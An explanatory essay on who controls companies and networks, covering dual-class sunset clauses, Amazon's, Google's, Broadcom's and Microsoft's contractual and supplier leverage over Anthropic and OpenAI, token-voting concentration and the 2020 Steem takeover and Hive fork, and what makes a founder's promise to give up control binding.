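There is little direct evidence on sunset clauses. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies that had listed over the previous fifteen years. Soon after listing, valuations were similar whether or not the founders' extra votes had an end date. Seven or more years later, companies whose founders could keep their extra votes forever traded at a significant discount to those with sunset clauses, as Bebchuk and Kastiel would predict. However, few of the companies had been listed for that long, and founders who accept a sunset clause may also differ from those who refuse one, for instance in being more willing to listen to shareholders.

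SpaceX's prospectus gives no expiry date for the Class B shares' extra votes. The shares lose those votes on most transfers, but transfers to family members, certain trusts and some nonprofits are exempt, so Musk could leave his control to his heirs. Other shareholders cannot add an expiry date against his wishes, because Class B holders must separately approve any change to the rights of their shares.

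## How do investors and suppliers gain influence without a majority of votes?

Elon Musk has enough votes to decide any SpaceX shareholder vote, but most company decisions never reach one. An investor can negotiate contractual rights that don't depend on a shareholder vote, and a supplier of scarce computing can influence a customer without owning any of it. Amazon and Google have negotiated such rights at Anthropic and also have influence as its computing suppliers. Together they own about 28% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on ordinary matters.

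Most of the public evidence about such arrangements comes from the filings for Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 and from a study by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. In January 2024 the commission ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on what they submitted up to September 2024. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They withheld many details to protect trade secrets, so they often attribute a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it. Two commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

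### Rights that investors negotiate

A veto is usually the strongest of these rights. Early investors often insist that a company get their consent before it sells itself, changes its charter or issues shares that rank ahead of theirs. They cannot choose an alternative, but an investor who can block a sale can ask for something in return for allowing it. Even non-voting shares carry a narrow veto in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, because a company there generally cannot change its charter to worsen the rights of one class of shares unless most of that class agrees. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no votes "except as otherwise required by law", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

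An investor's nominee on a board learns of plans early and can argue against them, but has only one vote and cannot force or block a decision when the other directors agree. The nominee also owes a legal duty to the company, not to the investor. An observer also learns of plans early and can speak at meetings, but cannot vote. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had earlier sat on both companies' boards for over three years.

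Information rights require a company to show an investor its accounts and sometimes much more. The FTC staff found that one cloud company looked at weekly revenue trends at the AI developer it had funded. One document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future demand for AI infrastructure. These rights don't let an investor block decisions, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, so the information could help them compete with the company that has to supply it.

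Exclusivity lets an investor stop a developer from using or selling through a rival during the contract. A parity clause is less restrictive. In at least one partnership, it barred the developer from releasing a model through its own service before the partner's cloud had it, and from selling customers a substantially better version directly. The developer could still work with other clouds, but it lost a way to draw customers away from its partner.

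Investors can gain influence through staged funding, in which they promise a total and pay it as the company meets targets. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon agreed in April 2026 to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as the company reached milestones for computing capacity. Google's conditional financing depends partly on Anthropic's revenue. Neither investor can order Anthropic to meet a target, but missing one can delay the money, which discourages plans that would reduce sales, such as holding back a model for more testing. The pressure is weak when a company has other funds, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the share sale alongside it.

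Rights to sell or convert shares give investors influence less directly. When the holder of a Class N share sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally becomes a Class A share with one vote. Sales by Amazon and Google could therefore create about 3.7 billion votes, but only within the 49.9% of the general vote that Class A holders share. A special share gives Anthropic's seven co-founders the other 50.1%. A large sale could also push the share price down, which gives managers a reason to stay on good terms with the holder. The seller would lose money too, since a 10% fall would cost Amazon about $16 billion on a stake worth $161 billion at the offering price.

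Amazon also holds loans to Anthropic that convert into shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the terms in the final prospectus. The loans had a principal of $6.2 billion and converted at about $3.37 a share, against an offering price of $83. Amazon chose not to waive a 12% ownership cap, which prevented most of the loans from converting at the listing. Its stake was 14.6% of the outstanding shares, so the cap presumably uses a broader share count. Full conversion would raise the stake to 23.6%.

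Amazon can take cash when the loans mature, or deduct what it is owed from certain payments it owes Anthropic. But a threat to demand repayment would not be very credible, because the remaining loans have a principal of only about $5.2 billion and convert into shares that were worth about $128 billion at the offering price.

### From Google to Anthropic and back

In March 2026 Google agreed to buy $10 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic and to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Anthropic could request the $20 billion if it met certain conditions in its computing contracts and hit revenue targets, which it says it has historically exceeded. Fortune had put the conditional part at $30 billion in June. Anthropic also signed a contract in March to run its models on Google's computers. As later amended, the contract requires Anthropic to spend at least $121.3 billion between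 April 2026 and July 2033, and to pay the difference if it uses less.

At the listing, Google exercised an option to buy another $10 billion of shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that Google and Nvidia were the joint largest buyers in a private sale that raised $26 billion from seven suppliers and partners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google's purchase halved the financing that Anthropic could still request, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google increased its stake, and Anthropic received money early that it might otherwise have had to earn by meeting targets.

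Anthropic can spend that $10 billion on Google's computing. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so the $10 billion would cover about seven months. Google records the payments as revenue and keeps its Anthropic shares, which could also rise in value if the computing helps Anthropic grow.

The FTC staff called this pattern "circular spending". One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and the developer's cloud commitment. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership.

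Suppliers' investments now cover a much smaller share of what Anthropic has committed to spend with them. In the deals that the FTC staff studied, Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion with it. By the listing, Google had invested about $33 billion, or 27% of the minimum Anthropic had guaranteed to spend with it, and Amazon had invested about $18 billion, or 16%. Customers and other investors will have to provide the rest. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so these deals are more than circular payments between two companies.

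The table gives the positions of Anthropic's three most closely connected suppliers, using prospectus figures from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Cape Fear Advisors and Zinner. The percentages exclude the extra shares the banks sold, which would lower them slightly.

| Supplier | Stake after the listing | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Further financing agreed |
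|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Up to $15 billion |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Up to $10 billion |
| Broadcom | 0.1% | About $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Up to $42 billion |

Broadcom is an unusual case because it owns hardly any shares in Anthropic. It helps Google design its AI chips, leases computing equipment based on them to Anthropic, and has agreed to lend Anthropic about a third of the rent. Anthropic gives Broadcom notes, which are written promises to pay later, instead of paying that part of the rent in cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. The rate is 13% if Anthropic issues the notes during a period of breach. At 9%, a $1 billion note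 would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

The loan to Anthropic would give Broadcom the most power if Anthropic defaulted. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that some defaults could make a large part of the rent due at once and also restrict Anthropic's use of the loan notes to pay it. Anthropic could therefore lose the financing when it most needed the money. While Anthropic pays on time, the loan gives Broadcom no say in how Anthropic runs its business.

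### Leverage in both directions

Anthropic has signed commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic can end its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. It therefore cannot credibly threaten to take its guaranteed spending elsewhere.

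If Google disliked a decision by Anthropic's board, it could refuse to sell Anthropic more capacity than the contract required, offer new chips to other customers first, or promote its own Gemini models more heavily. It could not vote against the directors or lawfully switch off capacity it had promised. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that cloud companies may put their own needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's. Anthropic also relies on the cloud companies to reach customers. Sales through their marketplaces rose from 11% of its revenue in 2023 to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026.

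Any damage Google did to Anthropic would lower the value of Google's shares in the company, which were worth about $147 billion at the offering price, more than the entire guaranteed minimum. Anthropic has also divided its business among suppliers. A May announcement by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, described Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms. A customer Google treated badly could still buy Claude through Amazon or Microsoft, although neither might be able to replace Google's computing capacity quickly.

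A large customer has leverage over its supplier because the supplier has to build data centres before getting paid. The minimum amount that Anthropic has guaranteed Amazon equals about 19% of the cloud orders that Amazon had yet to fulfil at the end of September. Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027. If Anthropic ran short of money, these suppliers would have a legal right to payment, but they might recover more by agreeing to easier terms. How much they needed to compromise would depend on what else they could do with the equipment. One cloud company told the FTC that it could resell its partner's capacity or use it internally if the partner failed to pay. That option puts the company in a stronger position when computing is scarce than after a slump.

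Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX is easier for either party to end. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from Musk's company under terms running into 2029, with payments rising to about $3.1 billion a month. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk, whose Grok models compete with Claude, could then withdraw a large amount of Anthropic's capacity within three months, though SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year in revenue if Anthropic canceled.

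### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came first from being its only cloud provider. OpenAI agreed to this in 2019 and reaffirmed it in 2023, so Microsoft could block OpenAI from running its models anywhere else. By October 2024 Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion. It also had a right to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion, and had built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use.

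Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." The licence made Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff more credible, because they could have continued much of their work there. But the licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide whether the company had achieved it.

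Microsoft's exclusivity loosened in January 2025, when OpenAI became free to rent new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. A larger change came with OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October 2025. Under the announced terms, Microsoft held about 27% of the for-profit business, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints that business's directors. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing capacity, and in return OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products was extended to 2032 and now covered models built after AGI. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

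Until the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI could still sell API access to its models only on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft therefore gave up its veto over where OpenAI ran its models but kept one over where OpenAI sold much of its service. OpenAI's board could no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI on its own. The companies had changed their terms several times by then, so some of these may not have lasted. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) still listed the $250 billion commitment among computing contracts and found no public cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

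### Documented and inferred influence

Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI is the clearest documented case of a supplier restricting an AI developer. OpenAI could not simply get more capacity from another cloud, and FTC staff cite an October 2024 press report that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was supplying servers too slowly. The staff also documented that cloud companies used their access to developers' financial data. At Anthropic, Google exercised its option to buy shares and Amazon refused to waive its ownership cap, but these decisions concerned the investors' own stakes, not how Anthropic developed or released its models.

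Other concerns are about what suppliers could do. The FTC staff listed three to watch: cloud companies might limit other developers' access to computing, contracts and technical barriers might make it harder for a developer to change clouds, and sensitive information might help a cloud company compete with its partner. Anthropic's warnings about conflicts of interest are weak evidence that a supplier has misused its position, because prospectuses list risks that may never materialise. Zinner notes that the fact that suppliers have rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. Outsiders cannot judge how close Anthropic is to missing Google's revenue targets, because Anthropic removed the figures from the contracts it published.

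*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the capital behind AI developers will prevent them from slowing down. It cites the size of Anthropic's computing commitments, but no investor who has demanded speed. In September 2026, two months before the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow its progress, so investors did not stop him from saying it.

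Acting on it would be more expensive. The $70.7 billion due within a year is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, before paying for anything else. But it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to add $117 billion from the share sales. Together, these sums would cover the year's commitments about three and a half times, so Anthropic could probably afford a short slowdown even if its investors disliked it. A long one would be harder to afford, because most of its commitments fall due in later years.

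## Who controls a network that nobody owns?

When Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, they had a company to bargain with. A blockchain or an open protocol has no shares and often no board, but somebody still has to write each new version of the software and persuade others to run it. Founders and early investors often have the means to do both. That can give them some control over the network, even though its supporters sometimes conclude from the lack of shares or a board that nobody can control it.

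### How a change reaches users

Uniswap, an exchange for trading tokens, runs as software on the Ethereum blockchain. Its token holders form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which votes with tokens on the software's rules and on how to spend a shared treasury. Between 2020 and 2022, anyone could suggest a change in Uniswap's online forum, but the suggestion then had to win at least 25,000 votes in one poll and 50,000 in another. To put it to the final, binding vote, a proposer had to control 2.5 million votes. Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) found in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* that only 27% of proposals got that far. A large early investor may be able to meet such a threshold alone, while most other holders need allies.

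Developers then write the code. Many work for the founder's company or depend on grants from the treasury, so whoever controls that money has a large say in which ideas become working software.

A proposed change to the rules then needs approval. Blockchain networks often put it to a vote of token holders, and founders and early investors may hold many of the tokens. An open protocol such as the Model Context Protocol relies on maintainers, who have permission to change the official version of the rules. A founder may be a maintainer or choose the others. If the founder's company owns the trademark, it also decides which version may use the name.

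An approved change to software like Uniswap's can take effect automatically, or the holders of an upgrade key may have to install it. Many networks impose a delay, called a timelock, so that people can inspect the change first. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a timelock protects nobody unless someone has the authority to cancel a harmful change before the delay ends. Networks often give that authority to a small committee, which may include founders.

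Validators have to install new software to change a blockchain itself. Founders or investors may own some of the validators' hardware, or have enough tokens to choose the validators. In 2018, the EOSIO blockchain's validators voted 16 out of 21 to replace the private key to a user's account, which settled a dispute over who owned the account. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues note in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* that people generally considered such keys impossible to change.

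Finally, wallets, websites and exchanges have to work with the new version. If most people reach the network through the founder's application, the founder can make a change almost useless by not supporting it. A founder who controls any step that others cannot bypass can therefore block a change, but usually needs to control several steps to force one through.

### Why token votes favour early holders

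Founders usually set aside tokens for themselves and their investors before the public can buy any, and early buyers pay the lowest prices. One vote per token turns that head start into votes, and low turnout magnifies it. If a founder holds a fraction f of the tokens and always votes, and a fraction p of all other tokens votes, the founder's share of the votes cast is

V = f / (f + p(1 − f)).

A founder who holds a fraction f of the tokens has a majority of the votes cast whenever the fraction p of the other tokens that vote is less than f/(1 − f). With 20% of the tokens, the founder has a majority whenever fewer than a quarter of the other tokens vote, even without shares that carry ten votes each.

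Turnout is often much lower than that. In *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*, Li, Xu and Duan (2023) studied three large blockchains whose token holders elect the validators. Almost half of the tokens had never been used to vote, and some single voters could change the result. An outsider can also exploit low turnout. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes how someone bought 4% of Yuan Finance's tokens in 2021 and used them to pass a proposal that handed over control of its governance.

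Projects often announce that founders and investors cannot sell their tokens for several years, but these insiders may still be able to vote with the locked tokens. Some blockchains even require holders to lock their tokens in order to vote, a practice called staking. If insiders vote with locked tokens that make up 40% of the total, and other holders vote with a tenth of the rest, the insiders cast 87% of the votes.

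Token holders who don't want to follow every proposal can delegate, letting someone else vote with their tokens. This brings more tokens into each vote, but *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) cites earlier research that found it can also concentrate voting power.

The most recent evidence comes from Madhwal and colleagues, who studied 54 DAOs. They started from 7,864 organisations listed on Tally, a website for DAO voting, and kept those with a traded token that they could match to price data. On 5 October 2026, in the 52 DAOs with usable figures, the median share of delegated votes was 42% for the largest delegate and 98% for the ten largest combined. In the median DAO, recent proposals drew votes from only about 4.3% of all tokens. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the researchers could check this, the largest delegate alone had enough votes to meet the quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid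 decision.

Other delegates could still outvote the largest one even if it met the quorum. Only 25 of the 54 DAOs in the sample had completed a vote in the previous year, but the proportion in which the largest delegate could meet the quorum was nearly the same among recently active DAOs, at 14 of 23. DAOs with more valuable tokens had more holders and more delegates, but the researchers found no reliable sign that their votes were less concentrated.

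These figures don't show whether the large delegates are founders, investors or independent people. Uniswap provides some evidence. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was one of its largest early backers and received a large allocation of tokens. Bongaerts and colleagues studied every wallet that was among the five largest voters in any Uniswap vote between September 2020 and April 2022. Wallets affiliated with a16z received far more delegated votes than others. In the eleven binding votes a16z took part in, its affiliates voted against it once. The researchers suspect that a16z used delegation to make its control look more dispersed than it was.

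Agreement in ten of eleven votes could also mean that most proposals that reached the last stage were uncontroversial. Independent delegates could gain influence, because wallets that had made successful proposals attracted more votes. Members of Uniswap's core team, many of whom hold large allocations of tokens, have publicly promised not to vote or make proposals. Outsiders would struggle to check whether they keep that promise, because wallets can be anonymous.

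### The takeover of Steem

Steem shows what can happen when such a promise fails. It was a blockchain for social media, and its main application, Steemit, was a website that paid people in tokens for popular posts. Steemit Inc., the company behind both, started the blockchain in March 2016, earlier than it had announced. This let the founders mine about 80% of the tokens (earn them by running the network's computers) before most people knew the network was live. The company gave away or spent many of these tokens, but in early 2020 it still held about 20% of the supply according to *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), or 30% according to *SoK*.

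Twenty elected validators, whom Steem called witnesses, ran the network, with one more place rotating among other candidates. They could change its rules if 17 of them agreed. The company had more than enough tokens to influence their election, but it repeatedly said that the tokens were for developing Steem and promised not to use them to vote on governance. Its *Steemit 2017 Roadmap* also included a plan to "decentralize the @steemit account stake".

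Nothing in the software enforced the promise. Users later pointed out that Steem had a command for giving up an account's voting rights, but only the account's owner could issue it. The main company account could still vote in 2020, so the company had evidently not used the command on it. The two sides had also fallen out before. *Open Letter to Ned/Steemit*, addressed to chief executive Ned Scott, describes how the company began withdrawing its staked tokens because it feared that a fork would freeze them. Even without the company's votes, Steem was not very decentralised. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that the witnesses seldom changed and that a few large holders might control their seats.

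In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called TRON, bought Steemit Inc. and its tokens for just under $8 million, without having made any promise about how he would vote with them.

On 23 February Steem's elected witnesses installed software that froze five company accounts. The witnesses wrote nearly all new entries in Steem's records, so they could freeze an account by refusing to process its transactions. The freeze blocked transfers and withdrawals as well as votes. In their *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* they called the measure temporary and reversible, and said they wanted to turn a good-faith agreement into one enforced by code. Some users who commented on the statement saw the freeze as theft. They asked why it had no end date, and why it stopped Sun from selling tokens if the concern was voting. Supporters replied that he could otherwise move tokens to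 new accounts and vote from there.

Sun replied publicly with a friendly letter, *Open Letter To Steem Community* (2020), in which he invited leading witnesses to a meeting on 6 March. But on 2 March, new validators replaced all twenty elected witnesses within an hour.

The votes came from three cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which held tokens for their customers. The exchanges staked more than 42 million of these tokens, as The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported, and let a single account vote on their behalf. The new validators immediately removed the freeze, and the company then used its own tokens to vote for them too. Customers had not agreed to this. Staked tokens normally took 13 weeks to withdraw in full, so the exchanges had locked up money that customers might want back at any time.

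Steem's voting rules made the takeover easier. Each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, and every vote counted at the full weight of the holder's tokens. A group with 51% of the votes could therefore fill all twenty elected places. If holders had instead had to divide their votes among candidates, opponents with a share Y of the votes could have concentrated them on four candidates, enough to deny an attacker the 17 approvals needed to change the rules. An attacker with a share X would then have had to satisfy

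X/17 > Y/4,

which requires about 81% of the votes. TRON, Sun's own blockchain, makes holders divide their votes in this way.

Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said that Binance had received no payment and that he had thought he was approving an ordinary upgrade. Binance and Huobi denied bribery and withdrew their votes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin nonetheless called the episode a "de facto bribe attack", in which exchanges offered customers convenience and took their votes.

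In *An Open Letter to the Community* (2020), Steemit's team admitted that the company had not previously used its tokens to elect witnesses, as Steem's validators are called. The team argued that freezing those tokens had taken away the company's property and might be criminal. It also made a new promise to use the company's votes for four to six weeks and then return control to the community. Voting records show that the company's main account was still helping to elect witnesses about five months later.

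Li and colleagues measured the effect by crediting each new block, or batch of transactions, to the voters who had elected the validator that produced it. Before the takeover, the 49 most influential voters together accounted for half of the blocks, but on the day of the takeover the top two did. Opponents then bought tokens and rallied other holders. By 8 March they had won back ten of the twenty places, leaving neither side with the 17 it needed to change the rules.

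### What the fork saved

Many of the former witnesses and users gave up the contest and created a fork called Hive on 20 March 2020. The February freeze was a soft fork, which only makes a blockchain's rules stricter, so computers running older software can carry on. Hive needed a hard fork, in which the new rules are incompatible with the old ones. The two blockchains share the same history up to a chosen block and then continue separately. Someone with 100 tokens before the split normally has 100 on each blockchain afterwards, but Hive's developers left out the company's early tokens so that Sun could not use them to take over Hive as well.

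The fork preserved people's accounts, posts and most of their balances. More than half of Steem's active applications moved to Hive, according to HackerNoon's *Inside Tron's Steem Takeover Attempt and the Birth of the Hive Blockchain*, a pro-Hive account. Most of the largest voters also left Steem within two months. Hive's votes were more widely spread from the start, with 29 voters accounting for half of its blocks on the day of the split, compared with five on Steem. Before the takeover, the figure was 49.

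Hive could not take the Steem name or the Steemit website. Sun's company still owned the website, which soon began hiding posts about Hive. Former users still had tokens on Steem but little say there. In May 2020 Steem's validators approved a change that took about 23 million tokens, then worth about $5 million, from 65 accounts, many belonging to opponents of the takeover. Sun denied any part in the decision, but his company's main account was still voting for validators at the time.

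After the fork, a small group could still decide who owned what. Hive's developers gave no tokens to some holders, many of them in South Korea, who had voted for Sun's validators. Those holders kept their tokens on Steem, so they lost less than the 65 account holders did, but they had no vote on their exclusion.

Other forks also show how much the outcome depends on who adopts the new rules. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) describes how Ethereum used a hard fork to reverse the effects of an attack on an early DAO. Some users rejected the change and continued under the original rules, but their network became known as Ethereum Classic, while the altered one kept the Ethereum name and most of the users.

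### Does open code remove founder control?

Advocates of blockchain often present it as a remedy for concentrated power in AI. In *Counterweights and Complementarities*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that blockchain can counter AI's tendency towards centralisation by dividing data, computing and control among many participants. They concede that a blockchain does not guarantee decentralisation, which also depends on how people design and govern the blockchain.

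Open code gives users real protection against founders, though some people go further and claim that founders cannot control software that anyone can read and copy. Users can look for hidden powers in the software and threaten to leave with a working copy, which may discourage a founder from mistreating them. Hive would have been much harder to build if Steem's code and records had been secret.

But Steem's code was open throughout, and the takeover did not depend on a secret flaw. Open code lets people read the voting rules, but it doesn't determine who has the votes. Anyone could see how many tokens the company and the exchanges held. As Li and colleagues observe, people had assumed that these holders were neutral and would not use their votes.

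Copying code also leaves behind much of what makes a network useful. Hive could reuse almost everything, but one of its developers still spent about $500,000 building it. Hive succeeded partly because the posts and balances its users cared about were in public records. Copies of World or the Model Context Protocol would start without the users who make the originals hard to replace, and a fork of Bittensor would need people to supply computers and AI work.

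EOSIO is the best counterexample to founder control. In December 2021 Block.one, which had launched the network, announced that it would transfer its early tokens to another firm. The validators changed the rules to stop Block.one from controlling those tokens, much as Steem's witnesses had done, but unlike on Steem, the change held. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* attributes the outcome to EOSIO's greater resistance to takeovers. The two networks had very similar voting rules, and both let each holder back 30 candidates at full weight. But Block.one's tokens were only about 6% of the supply, compared with about 20% for Steemit Inc., so Block.one would have needed many more allies to replace the validators.

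## What makes a promise to give up control binding?

Steemit Inc.'s promise not to vote with its tokens lasted only until Justin Sun bought the company, because little except the risk to the company's reputation discouraged breaking it. A promise becomes a commitment when something makes breaking it difficult or damaging to whoever made it.

### Why a founder might promise sincerely and later want out

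In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) showed that people can gain from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". One of his examples is the right to be sued, which helps a company despite seeming like a burden, because few people would otherwise lend it money or sign a contract with it. A founder who can make a binding promise to give up control has a similar advantage, because developers will build on a network more readily if they know that its founder cannot later turn against them.

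The founder gets most of the benefit of the promise early, when the project needs users and investors and control over it is worth little. Most of the sacrifice comes years later, when the users have arrived and would find it hard to leave, and control may be worth billions. By then, even a founder who made the promise sincerely may be better off breaking it.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) studies the same problem in seventeenth-century England. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest, but his lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay. That reason weakens when a war threatens his throne, because future loans are worth nothing to him if he loses it. A founder whose company is running out of money may reason the same way.

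The settlement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 limited the English Crown more effectively than taking away individual powers had. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court, in 1641, but later kings found other ways to weaken their opponents, such as rewriting the charters of towns that elected members of Parliament. Under the settlement, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, so the threat to remove another was credible. The new king, William III, also had a reason to accept these limits, because Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight France.

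Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders trusted the government more. War also gave the government more reason to borrow, but earlier kings had wanted money too and had resorted to forcing people to lend it.

A written contract cannot cover every case, so it matters who has the right to decide whatever it leaves out. Oliver Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), a revised version of his Nobel lecture, illustrates this with a power plant that locates beside a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the plant turns out to need coal with little ash, which the contract does not mention. The mine can demand a high price because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. A founder who promises to hand over a network "once it is mature" keeps the right to decide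 when that is, unless the promise names someone else to judge maturity. If the founder keeps that right, users who have built on the network are in the same position as the power plant.

### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose a founder cares only about money and would gain G by breaking a promise. Let d be the chance that somebody detects the breach, e the chance that somebody then enforces the promise, and P the loss that the founder suffers if they do. The founder keeps the promise as long as

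G < d × e × P.

Suppose the chance of detecting a broken promise (d) is 0.5, the chance of enforcement after detection (e) is 0.4, and the penalty (P) is $10 billion. The expected loss is then $2 billion, which is enough to deter a founder who would gain $0.5 billion from breaking the promise but not one who would gain $20 billion. Even certain detection and enforcement would not deter the second founder, who could lose only $10 billion.

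The gain from breaking a promise to give up control can grow over time. If it starts at $0.5 billion and doubles every year, it reaches $2 billion after two years and passes $20 billion during the sixth. A fixed penalty that looks enormous when a start-up agrees to it may therefore be small compared with the gain when the time comes to give up control.

P is the founder's own loss, which may be much less than the company's. If a court makes the company pay $10 billion, a founder who owns a tenth of the company bears about $1 billion. An order that only reverses the breach deters even less. In the invented case, the founder would have an 80% chance of keeping the gain and would otherwise end up back at the start, so the founder would lose nothing by trying.

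In Hart's example, a manager owes $120 and runs a business that will earn another $100 before its assets wear out. The lender can seize the business if the manager does not pay, but the manager is still better off keeping the $120 and losing the business.

The model leaves out conscience, which keeps many people to their word when they could profit by breaking it. It also leaves out reputation, unless P includes the future business that a known promise-breaker would lose. Schelling points out that reputation works only if the public can learn what someone promised and what that person did. A founder who appoints the auditors or trustees may also be able to lower d and e. People also misjudge the odds, and a founder may break a promise because they believe the company's mission requires it. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) similarly argues that Schelling's own theory misrepresents how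 governments bargained over Cuba and Vietnam. The formula is more useful for comparing the terms of promises than for predicting what a particular founder will do.

### What a binding text must specify

Schelling warned that visible loopholes weaken a commitment. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw his ideas at work while employed on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe. In an example he took from the plan, the agency in charge announced in 1950 that countries with especially sound policies would get more aid. It had not decided how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had paid the reward.

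A promise to give up control leaves similar gaps unless its text settles the following:

- Who gives up which power. "Stepping back" could mean selling shares, leaving the board or handing over an upgrade key.
- The date or event that triggers the transfer. Hart cites a study of venture capital contracts in which control often shifted when a measurable figure, such as earnings, fell below a set level.
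- How anyone can tell that the transfer is complete. If the real aim is hard to observe, the text needs a visible substitute for it.
- Who can enforce the promise. That person needs a reason to act as well as the right to do so.
- What happens after a breach, such as a payment, a court order or an automatic loss of votes.
- Who can amend the text. A founder who can rewrite a promise alone has given up very little.

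*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes two pledges that differ greatly on these points. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation stated that the company "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". A company that publishes a model's files gives up the power to decide who can use it. Anthropic's charter set a date after which the holders of its Class T shares, all of which belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would elect three of its five directors. The table shows the terms as of early 2025, except for the last entry, which dates from 2026.

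| Term | OpenAI's pledge | Anthropic's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives up which power | The company, over unspecified technology | Other shareholders, over three of five board seats |
| Date or trigger | "When applicable" | 24 May 2027, or eight months after raising $6 billion in total, whichever came first |
| Measure of completion | None | The trust has elected three directors |
| Who can enforce | Usually only directors and the state attorney general | The company and certain groups of shareholders can sue the trustees |
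| Remedy | None in the clause | Trust agreement not public |
| Who can amend | Not stated in the clause | A supermajority of shareholders |

It would be very hard to show that OpenAI had broken its pledge, because the company could always reply that publication was not applicable. Anyone who knows how each director was chosen can check whether Anthropic has kept its pledge. It was harder to check whether Anthropic had met the trigger of raising $6 billion, because it was then a private company. The chapter concludes only that Anthropic appeared to have done so by the first half of 2024.

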